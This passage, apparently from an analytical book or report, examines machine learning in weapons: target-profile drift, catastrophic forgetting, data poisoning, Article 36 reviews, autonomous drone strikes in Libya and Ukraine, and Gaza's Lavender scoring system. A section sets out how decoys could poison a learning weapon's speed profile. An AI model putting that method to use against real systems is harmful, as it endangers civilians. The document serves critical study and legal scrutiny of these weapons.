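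The constant average is a simplification. It would probably fall with the limits, because the weapon would accept slower vehicles and reject some faster ones. If the average always stayed 15 km/h below the mean, ten updates would bring the mean to 45 and the lower limit to 25, and the mean would keep falling. With a constant average of 45, the mean could never fall below 45. On a road with very few slow vehicles, the drift might soon stop.

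A check that compared each profile with the previous one could easily miss the drift, because no update in the table moves the mean by more than 1.5 km/h. A comparison with the profile at launch would reveal it. The designers could also set the lower limit at 40 km/h and allow learning only to raise it. A neural network has no single limit to restrict in this way, so they would have to retest it on labelled images after every update.

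### Losing earlier skills

Training on correct labels can also do damage. When a network learns something new, it often adjusts parameters that it needs for older tasks. If the new data contain no old examples, training does not penalise the network for getting the old ones wrong, and it can lose the ability to do those tasks. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A very simple recogniser might give an object 0.5 points for having tracks and 0.5 for having a gun barrel. A tank scores 1, and the weapon attacks anything that scores at least 0.8. The army then moves to a region full of bulldozers, which have tracks but no barrel. Each bulldozer scores 0.5, and somebody correctly labels them all as non-targets, which should score 0. Training on bulldozers alone reduces the points for tracks to 0 but leaves the points for a barrel at 0.5, because no bulldozer has one. A tank now scores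 only 0.5, so the weapon ignores it. Training on tanks and bulldozers together could have produced 0 points for tracks and 1 for a barrel, which gives both the correct score.

In this example the weapon misses a target, but forgetting could also lead it to attack civilians. Suppose the developers had added ambulances as a fourth class, and the weapon then spent a month in an area without any. Training raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the others, so every update would lower the ambulance score. When an ambulance did appear, its ambulance score might be too low to stop the attack.

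The usual remedy for forgetting is to store old examples and mix them with the new ones. This takes memory and computing power, which are easier to provide in a data centre than on a small drone. Forgetting also matters when people retrain a system quickly. Lockheed Martin gives no figures for how well SensorMAX recognised older sounds after its five-minute updates.

### Poisoned data

An enemy could cause drift on purpose by controlling what the weapon observes, which is a form of data poisoning. Unlike the adversarial inputs described earlier, poisoned data change the recogniser's parameters, so the errors can continue after the enemy stops interfering.

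In the speed example, an enemy could send decoys along the road at 1 km/h above the lower limit and slow them down as the limit fell. If the weapon accepted only decoys, their average speed would be 19 km/h below the mean, and each update would lower the mean by 1.9 km/h. After 11 updates, the weapon would accept only vehicles travelling between about 19 and 59 km/h. The enemy's real convoys could then drive past at 60 km/h, outside the profile, while a farmer driving at 20 km/h would be a target.

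This would be hard in practice. The enemy would need to know roughly where the limit was, and ordinary traffic would dilute the decoys' effect. The weapon might also destroy the decoys, though remote-controlled old cars may be cheap enough to lose. The attack would be easier if the weapon also learned from vehicles it watched but did not fire on.

The Oxford Politics Blog warned that an enemy could spoof the sensor data that a learning weapon constantly needs, but it was worried about someone hijacking the weapon. Poisoning the data a weapon learns from does not require access to its software.

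Retraining between missions has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An army could park inflatable tanks where enemy drones would film them, and a tired annotator might label them as real. But annotators can compare pictures from different days and delete the bad ones, and engineers can go back to the previous model if the new one performs badly.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

International law requires many states to check a new weapon before they use it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state must determine during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the purpose is to keep a weapon out of service if its use would always be unlawful, and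 to impose conditions if its use would only sometimes be unlawful.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Britain conducts reviews but publishes nothing about them, as Lord Browne of Ladyton pointed out to the House of Lords witnesses.

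Sharkey supports Article 36, but he told the committee that it was almost impossible to apply to an autonomous weapon. Reviewers can look at how much kinetic energy a bomb produces, but nobody has a formal method for testing how an autonomous weapon will behave on a battlefield, particularly against other military systems.

For most weapons that go on learning after deployment, reviewers probably cannot assess in advance everything the weapon might learn, because they would have to predict both what it will encounter and how its parameters will change in response. Many lawyers therefore favour repeating the legal review while the weapon is in service. States that conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change may matter legally, and there is no obvious reason to treat a change made by the weapon's own software differently from one made by an engineer.

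But Article 36 is meant to prevent any use of unlawful weapons. If a weapon learns a new behaviour on Monday and lawyers examine it on Friday, it may have spent four days fighting in a way that nobody has reviewed. Repeated field reviews are therefore lawful only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. The greater the legal risk of what it might learn, the tighter the limits on its learning or the shorter the time between reviews must be.

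In the speed example, no accepted vehicle can be more than 20 km/h below the mean, so a single update can lower the limits by at most 2 km/h. Suppose the reviewers conclude that attacks on vehicles slower than 35 km/h would carry too great a risk to civilians. The lower limit starts at 40 and could fall to 36 after two updates and 34 after three. The weapon may therefore update itself twice and must then stop learning until the next review. If it updated every hour, the lawyers would have to review it again within three hours for it to keep learning. It would be simpler to prevent the limit from ever going below 35. Reviewers would find it much harder to calculate how far one update could change a neural network's behaviour.

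A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target would not need a new review, because it is only getting better at something the reviewers have already approved. But if it learns to fire when civilians are closer to the target, because this destroys more targets, it creates a new legal risk and the reviewers have to review the weapon again.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* finds a comparable rule in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations. Under it, "significant changes" should lead to a new review, but some minor changes need not. Drift makes this distinction hard to apply. Lowering the minimum speed in a target profile by 1.5 km/h is a minor change, but ten such updates can make tractors fit the profile.

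Field reviews would also need people who understand both the law and the software. Buchan thinks a commander could legally carry out a review with a legal adviser, but that the two may lack the technical knowledge to review an AI system. If Walker is right about how quickly the weapons diverge, they would have to review each weapon separately.

### Control against adaptation

Moyes thinks that better reviews would not be enough. He argues that nobody can effectively control a weapon that learns its target profile in use, because the person who launches a weapon has to be able to predict what will trigger it. He told the House of Lords committee that a profile that changes after launch poses much the same problem as one the operator cannot understand. Article 36 does not solve this, because reviewers can only apply existing law, which in his view does not clearly require users to understand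 their weapons. He wants a new rule that clearly requires this, along with limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches a similar conclusion from existing law. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. If machine learning can change how the weapon works after activation, the commander may be unable to do this. The ICRC thinks such a weapon is potentially indiscriminate by nature, which would make it illegal already.

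The argument against freezing a model is that it becomes outdated. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RAS-AI) Capability* points out that data from real operations may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading. This makes a model's performance "fragile and transient", so an army has to keep retraining the model on data from recent missions. Lockheed Martin makes the same argument for Aegis, which now faces drones that do not behave like ballistic missiles.

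An outdated model can be dangerous to civilians as well as useless to soldiers. Suppose that only fighters drove a certain pick-up truck when the developers collected their images, but a year later farmers drive it too. A weapon that stopped learning before deployment will still classify the truck as military. A commander could know exactly what would trigger the weapon, as Moyes wants, and it would still attack farmers. Predictability alone therefore does not make a weapon safe, although it allows a commander who hears about the farmers to keep the weapon away from them.

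This is a good argument for frequent updates, but people can make those between missions. Learning in use has an advantage only if conditions change faster than people can label new data and send an update, or if jamming blocks the update. SensorMAX suggests that the first problem may become rare, at least where operators are available to label data. Jamming is harder to deal with, and it also prevents anyone from checking what the weapon has learned.

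A warship under attack by a new type of missile can't simply hold its fire, so its defences are probably the best candidate for learning in use, especially on the open sea, where few civilians are nearby. But the same learning could widen the profile of a hostile missile until it included a friendly jet or an airliner, just as the profile of a military lorry came to include a tractor.

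## Drones that chose their own targets: Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Drones reportedly chose their own targets in Libya in 2020, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, and in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. There is no sign that any of them kept learning after launch. They matter because a recogniser may have determined what they attacked while nobody was watching. The evidence is much stronger for Zaporizhzhia than for Libya, but it does not show that a recogniser mistook one thing for another in any of the three cases.

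### Who picks the target

Many drones in Ukraine use machine learning but do not choose their own targets. A pilot watches the drone's video and selects a vehicle on the screen. Software then steers the drone to it over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this "last mile" guidance, or more exactly, final-approach autonomy. Russian forces introduced machine vision with the Lancet-3 loitering munition in 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In that June 2025 report, the institute judged that such drones still needed people to tell targets apart.

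A drone that selects its own targets gets a route or an area and a set of target types, and its recogniser finds and selects targets of those types. By 2026 George Barros, the same institute's director of innovation, was saying in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that Ukraine's Hornet drone can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select it as a target even without a connection to the pilot.

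The two designs differ in how much time passes between a person's last look at the scene and the strike. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, but it would take 48 minutes to reach a target 80 km away. Most of the Hornet strikes in videos that France 24 analysed were more than 80 km from the front line.

| | Final-approach autonomy | Self-selected target |
|---|---|---|
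| Who picks the object | A pilot, from live video | The recogniser |
| What the software has to do | Keep following the same object | Find and label an object in a new scene |
| Age of the last human look, in the example | About 11 seconds | Up to 48 minutes |
| Likely error | Sliding from the target to something beside it | Attacking something that merely resembles a target |

News reports often blur the distinction between drones that choose their own targets and drones that only steer themselves to a target a pilot has chosen. *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* (Khomenko, 2025) describes a Russian loitering munition first seen in February 2025, probably the V2U, which entered combat that month. But Ukrainian air-defence experts say some of the V2U's tests involved only the final approach, so a pilot would already have chosen the target.

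### One paragraph about Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. It became famous because of a paragraph in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo.

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive with Turkish support and drove Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

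The second statement describes how the weapons were set up and strongly suggests that they could attack alone, but it doesn't establish that one did. The "or" in the first statement leaves open which weapon made any given attack, and the Panel's phrase "remotely engaged" might imply an operator. In its account of the fighting, the Panel attributed no death to a Kargu-2, described no particular attack by one, and mentioned no analysis of a drone's software. Its firmest finding about the Kargu-2 was that Turkey had breached the embargo by supplying it.

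The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the Panel had not said for certain that such systems killed anyone. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* added that the Panel had not established whether the drone was in manual or autonomous mode. The Verge made similar points in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the law of war. But The Verge also wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" because of the drones. The Panel used those words about Pantsir air-defence systems, not people.

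Experts disagreed about how much to infer from the Panel's report. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did much to spread the story, thought the Panel had heavily implied that the attacks used machine learning. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had been. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

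Turkey denied the story. The EurAsian Times reports that the chief executive of STM, the state-owned manufacturer, insisted that an operator has to press a button. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, a Turkish official named Demir maintains that the procedure for giving the final order is clear, and the article notes that the Panel's sources were confidential. But STM had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people. The advertising and the denials could both be true if the drone has an autonomous mode that nobody used in Libya. Kallenborn explained why this is hard to check from outside: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

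The Panel's account of the offensive describes convoys and retreating fighters. It mentions neither a malfunction nor civilian victims of the drone, so it does not support the later story that a Kargu-2 malfunctioned and killed civilians. If a Kargu-2 did attack by itself, its recogniser might have identified every target correctly.

Kallenborn still had good reason to care about the case. Older loitering munitions respond to radar signals, which a child walking down the street does not emit, but a weapon that recognises people by their appearance might classify the child as a soldier. He considered it an open question how often such errors happen in real use, and the Libyan evidence cannot resolve it.

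### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The Bakhmut case has a named witness, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who says the drones attacked by themselves. In June 2026 he told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near the contested town of Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relates his account. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line in what he called "Terminator mode", searched for targets and attacked them. Nobody received video from the drones or could contact them. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

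Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he has a reason to exaggerate what they can do. But he was also admitting to something his government officially does not allow, and he said his company had not repeated the trial, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. No investigator is reported to have examined a drone, a body or the truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an attack hard to review and easy to deny.

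Ukraine officially says it does not field systems that select and attack targets without a person. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this would outlaw the final-approach software that Ukraine has used for years. Tom's Hardware reports that the ban covers only fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage, which seems more likely to be right. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban.

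The results are too sketchy to judge the recogniser. If "a couple" means two and each drone hit one target, seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for. Several may have hit the same truck, or some may have missed, found nothing, or struck objects that the pilots did not see or Kokhanovskyy did not mention. Without a full list of what the drones attacked, nobody can calculate their precision. It is also unclear whether the truck was military or what the soldiers were doing. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That may be why the company did not repeat the test, but there could be other reasons, including the government's ban.

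Kokhanovskyy said of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed." A weapon used like this does not need to tell soldiers from farmers, because the person who chooses the area has already assumed it contains no farmers. That person judges the context once, before launch, and nothing later corrects a mistake.

Suppose that the recogniser detects people but cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and that the drones hit ten people at random. If one person in 50 in the area is a civilian, the chance of killing at least one civilian is:

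1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

If one person in ten is a civilian, the chance rises to about 65 per cent, even though the drones and their software are the same. The person who chooses the area can therefore do more to protect civilians than an engineer who makes the recogniser slightly better at detecting people.

A commander may know from days of reconnaissance that an area on the front line contains no civilians. In that case the design is less reckless than Kokhanovskyy's words make it sound. But the law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and a soldier in any area may surrender after the drones have taken off. A drone that loses its position because of jamming could also stray out of the area and apply a rule meant for the front line to a village behind it.

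An anti-personnel mine works in a similar way, since the person who lays it decides where anyone who steps on it will be hurt. But a mine can remain dangerous for years after the soldiers have left. A quadcopter's battery soon runs down, so the commander's judgement about the area has to hold for only a short time. In a 2021 statement reprinted by Rešlová, the ICRC recommended limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. The Bakhmut test might have met those limits, but it would still have broken the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

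### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 km from the front line. Most of what is publicly known about the attack comes from Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a large model aeroplane. Before launch, its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and loaded pictures of the terrain into its computer so that it could follow landmarks with its camera. According to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the investigation, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The sources for this were the region's military governor, the commander of the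 city's air defences and a crew on duty that day.

Once the drone was close to the petrol station, its software was supposed to choose the exact target by itself. Experts and military officials told Kramer that this was most likely the propane tanks, which the recogniser had learned to identify. Before reaching them, the drone failed to fly over a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider reports that it failed to fly around the building, so it is unclear whether the drone was trying to go over or around it.

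The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) called the deaths the first inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop, a broader claim that is much harder to check.

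"Guided entirely by AI" is also too strong, because people chose the petrol station and left the software to fly the drone there and pick an object. No published flight record shows whether the software had already identified the tanks when the drone hit the wall.

### What investigators found in the wreckage

Zaporizhzhia is the only one of the three cases in which investigators reportedly read a drone's software. Ukrainian air-defence commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had no antennas and carried computer modules from the American chip company Nvidia. The module, a Jetson Orin, is a small computer for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars.

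A missing antenna does not prove much by itself. Some pilots in this war control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, and a drone can also follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates without a pilot. According to Antena 3's account of the New York Times investigation, the second explanation is possible, but such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. However, the chip could be there only for navigation, because comparing a camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain also takes computing power.

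The code is therefore the most important evidence. Ukrainian officials say the module was unencrypted and they could read which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. If they are right, and no pilot had a link to the drone, only the software could have selected a target near the petrol station. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

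Outsiders have confirmed much less. The officials showed reporters guidance units from two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained Jetson Orins, but not what software they ran. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in The New York Times. The Insider refers to modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones, while Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei* reports that investigators also found one in the drone that killed the three. The published accounts do not include the code or name any examiner from outside Ukraine.

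Bondar called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is good evidence of that, but weak evidence of what happened on 6 July, because Russia uses it for several purposes. Tom's Hardware lists it in the Molniya and the V2U, as well as in an upgraded Shahed attack drone and a cruise missile. Some versions cost only $249 and fall outside the American export controls on AI chips for data centres.

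Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in publicising Russian weapons that contain American parts, but its claim fits a wider pattern. Officials say that Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May and launched them in waves, and that some failed to explode and survived largely intact. The drones could not send back results, but Russian reconnaissance drones often film such strikes. The fatal drone in Zaporizhzhia therefore probably chose its own target, though an independent examination of its module would make the case much stronger.

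### Three explanations for three deaths

The plainest explanation is that people sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Local officials say that Russia has used these tests to attack pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as military recruitment centres, and that they don't know why it chose those targets. A petrol station might be a lawful target if it supplied an army, but none of the accounts mentions evidence that this one did. If the operators wanted to hit a civilian site, searching for propane tanks was not an error by the recogniser. A perfect recogniser would have found the tanks more reliably, and an explosion at the tanks might have killed more people than the one at the wall.

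Ukraine has tested a similar capability on different targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told The New York Times that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilian had died. This is his own assessment of a programme he oversaw. Even so, the two sides' tests illustrate how heavily the outcome depends on what people program the weapon to look for.

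The three died where they did because of a navigation failure. The drone was supposed to reach the petrol station but hit a building on the way. Perhaps its stored pictures did not show the building's height, or it reacted too late, or a gust of wind or earlier damage pushed it off course. Nobody has published data that would distinguish these causes. If the software failed to detect the building, it misread the scene, but the error was about an obstacle, not about who or what was a lawful target. A piloted drone, or an ordinary one on a programmed route, could have hit the same building.

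It is also possible that the people made no difference to the drone's calculations. A recogniser that searches only for propane tanks gives a tank the same score whether the forecourt is empty or crowded. Its designers could also train it to recognise people and add a rule such as "abort if anyone is within 50 metres of the target". The descriptions of the code mention objects to attack but no such rule, though officials may have described only part of it.

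This explanation would matter more if the drone had hit the tanks. A rule about people near the target might not have saved those beside the wall, because the explosion there was unintended and the drone's camera may never have shown them. An aborted flight would also have had to end somewhere, and a one-way drone already over a city needs a safe place to come down or a warhead that reliably switches off. Holding fire is therefore a harder way to deal with uncertainty than it seemed earlier.

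Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition, and that the city's defences include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. The sheeting may well protect a tank. But a drone that can't recognise the tank may attack a pump, or a tank at another site, if its rule is to attack the next best match.

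In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that deaths like these escape laws that depend on individual intent. He writes, "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim." This fits the Bakhmut test quite well, but it fits Zaporizhzhia less well because the operators there also selected a place, a petrol station in an inhabited city, and could have foreseen that people would be near it. Investigators could ask who chose that station and why without understanding the recogniser. His argument would be stronger for a drone that was given a lawful target, such as a military fuel depot, but attacked a petrol station because the tanks looked alike. Neither Ukrainian case is known to have involved such an error.

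### Is a weapon that can see safer?

Some experts draw the opposite conclusion from such drones and argue, Kramer reports, that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons. A weapon with a camera and recognition software can make a decision before it strikes, which an unguided bomb or artillery shell can't do. The idea predates the war in Ukraine. In a 2013 report excerpted by Rešlová, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, described the view that autonomous weapons need not be perfect, only better than the people who would otherwise decide. He wrote that if they did become better, there might even be a duty to use them.

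The argument is strong when the alternative is unguided fire. Suppose an army fires ten unguided rockets at a military fuel depot beside a housing estate. Two hit the depot and eight land elsewhere. If the army used ten drones that recognise fuel tanks instead, seven might hit the depot and three might crash or find nothing. The drones would do more military damage and cause at most three stray explosions instead of eight, which is better for the people on the estate even though the drones make mistakes.

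But a camera can make a weapon more accurate without preventing it from attacking people. The drones in this example are safer because someone aimed them at a military depot and they hit it more often. A recogniser that stops an attack when it detects people would be an additional safeguard, but there is no evidence that the Molniya had one. If operators choose a civilian target, better accuracy only makes the drone more likely to hit it.

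The army may also launch more attacks. If drones are so cheap that it launches 100 of them where it would once have fired ten rockets, the same failure rate produces up to 30 stray explosions, nearly four times as many as before. The estate is then no safer, even though each weapon is less likely to go astray. For many attacks in Ukraine, a piloted drone is a fairer comparison than a rocket, because the pilot can see the target through the camera and turn away if a child appears. Pilots also make mistakes, and they have become prime targets, which is one reason both armies want drones that don't need them.

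## Lavender: scoring people as targets in Gaza

Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and Israeli officers used the scores to choose whom to bomb. The reporting on it is the most detailed public account of a learned model misreading people's lives with lethal results.

Most of what is known comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, produced with the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 spoke to him anonymously. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said and denies that it uses AI to identify militants.

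Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international law researcher who co-wrote a paper on Lavender with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, explains in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that Lavender works at an early stage of targeting. Its results go into other systems for coordination and timing, and eventually into the attack schedules of aircraft, artillery and ground troops. People had more time to notice a mistake with Lavender than they would with a drone that has no radio link, which may strike seconds after its recogniser computes a label.

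### From a list of militants to a score for everyone

According to the officers, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on information about known members. It learned which features those people shared, then searched for the same features in everyone else.

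A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book describes a "target machine" without naming Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined a February 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI, who described a tool for "finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was either Lavender or one based on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning.

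The recogniser in the ambulance example trained on pictures that all had labels. In positive-unlabelled learning, developers have a list of confirmed cases and a much larger group whose status they don't know. The model can learn how likely a person with certain features is to be on the list, but the developers want to know how likely that person is to be a member. The simplest way to get from one to the other is:

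chance of being a member = chance of being on the list ÷ share of all members who are on the list

Suppose the list contains one in ten of all members, and 5 per cent of the people with a certain pattern of phone calls are on it. The formula then gives everyone with that pattern a 50 per cent chance of being a member.

This works only if the list is like a random sample of the members. One officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and so did not know who they were. The confirmed cases were therefore probably not typical of the junior members Lavender was supposed to find. Nobody outside the military knows which version of the method it used or whether it corrected for this.

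The list may also have contained people who were not fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil-defence workers. A model trained on their calls would learn to give high scores to other people with civilian jobs. It would be working as trained, because those people would resemble its examples.

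### Who resembled a militant

The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil-defence workers and relatives of militants, because they communicated in similar patterns to militants. Both a militant's brother and the other members of his unit may phone him every day, so contact with a militant is a shortcut feature. Lavender also flagged people who had the same name and nickname as an operative.

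B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The score might have been right for the phone's previous owner, but the military then bombed the new owner at home with his family. A better model of militants' behaviour would not have helped, because the error was about who had the phone.

War also changed how well some features indicated membership. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory may change phones, borrow a relative's handset or move repeatedly to survive. This is distribution shift. To illustrate its possible effect with invented figures, suppose that in peacetime 40 per cent of members change phones often, but only 2 per cent of other people do. Frequent changes then multiply the odds that someone is a member by 40 ÷ 2, or 20. If 3 per cent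 of the population are members, a person who often changes phones has a 38 per cent chance of being one. In wartime, 60 per cent of members and 50 per cent of everyone else might change phones often. The multiplier then drops to 1.2, and the chance to less than 4 per cent. A model trained only on peacetime data would still multiply the odds by 20.

Some disagreements about who was a militant were over the definition, not the data. One source asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary is an operative, and whether someone who has left the organisation still counts. Developers have to answer such questions when they label the training examples. As with Yusef's cats and dogs, people chose the classes, and training the model could not show whether they had chosen well. International law sets a narrower test for who may be targeted than a connection to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil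 government.

### What "90 per cent accurate" means

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists, according to the officers. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that about 3,700 of those people were wrongly flagged.

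The true number could easily have been higher or lower. If the sample had 300 people, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The staff who checked the sample may also have used the loose definition of an operative that one of the sources complained about. A check in October also could not show how accurate the list would be after someone changed the threshold.

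Officers reportedly changed the threshold. B. said his superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on a day without any "we attacked at a lower threshold". The total depended on where officers set the threshold, and 37,000 was its peak. When they defined an operative more broadly, he said, the list began to include civil-defence workers and police officers.

The effect of the threshold depends on how rare members are in the population, or the base rate. Suppose that a city of 1,000,000 people has 30,000 members of an armed group. A model detects 90 per cent of them, which is 27,000 people. It also wrongly flags just 1 per cent of the other 970,000, which is 9,700 people. The share of flagged people who really are members, called precision in the discussion of the marines' test, is:

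27,000 ÷ (27,000 + 9,700) ≈ 74 per cent

So more than a quarter of the people on the list would not be members, even though the model would correctly classify 99 per cent of non-members. The list could quickly get worse under two other settings.

| Members detected | Non-members wrongly flagged | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of list that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
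| 95% | 3% | 28,500 | 29,100 | 49% |
| 90% | 10% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |

Lowering the threshold could produce the second row, where the model finds 1,500 more members but also flags 19,400 more non-members. A reader told that a model is "90 per cent accurate" might assume that it classifies 90 per cent of members and 90 per cent of non-members correctly, as in the third row. The result of the Israeli check was more favourable than that, because the staff sampled people already on the list and so measured precision directly. To reach a precision of 90 per cent in this invented city while finding 27,000 members, a model could wrongly flag only about one non-member in 320. Small changes in people's behaviour could be enough to push the error rate above that limit.

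### Twenty seconds and a voice

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the person was a man, usually from his voice, because the army believed the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

The check would catch some mistakes, such as a militant's wife flagged because he had given her his phone, but it would miss a son flagged for the same reason. In the first row of the table, if half of the 9,700 wrongly flagged people were women, the check would remove 4,850 of them and raise the correct share of the list from 74 to 85 per cent. But many of the people the officers described as typical mistakes, such as police officers and militants' brothers, would have been men. If only one in ten of the wrongly flagged were women, the correct share would rise to 76 per cent.

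The officer needed context missing from the score: who had the phone now, what that person did for a living, and whether he had left the organisation years ago. The officer could not learn any of this from hearing a man's voice. The officers also said they did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had given someone a high score. In earlier wars, an officer had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing before the military could kill him at home. That process could have revealed some of Lavender's mistakes because it used evidence other than the score.

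Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. If each check took an hour, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days. An hour may not be enough to establish who somebody is, but the figures suggest that the check was short by choice, to save time, and not simply because people could do no more. One source defended the choice, saying that it was not worth investing time in a junior militant, and that in war one has to accept the margin of error and the risk of killing civilians by mistake.

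Automation bias is the obvious explanation for such brief checks. Human Rights Watch writes that studies have found it in military applications too. An experimenter can measure automation bias by giving two groups the same cases and showing only one group the machine's advice, some of it deliberately wrong. If the advised group makes more mistakes on the cases where the advice was wrong, the advice has misled them. No public evidence suggests that anyone has tested Lavender's users this way.

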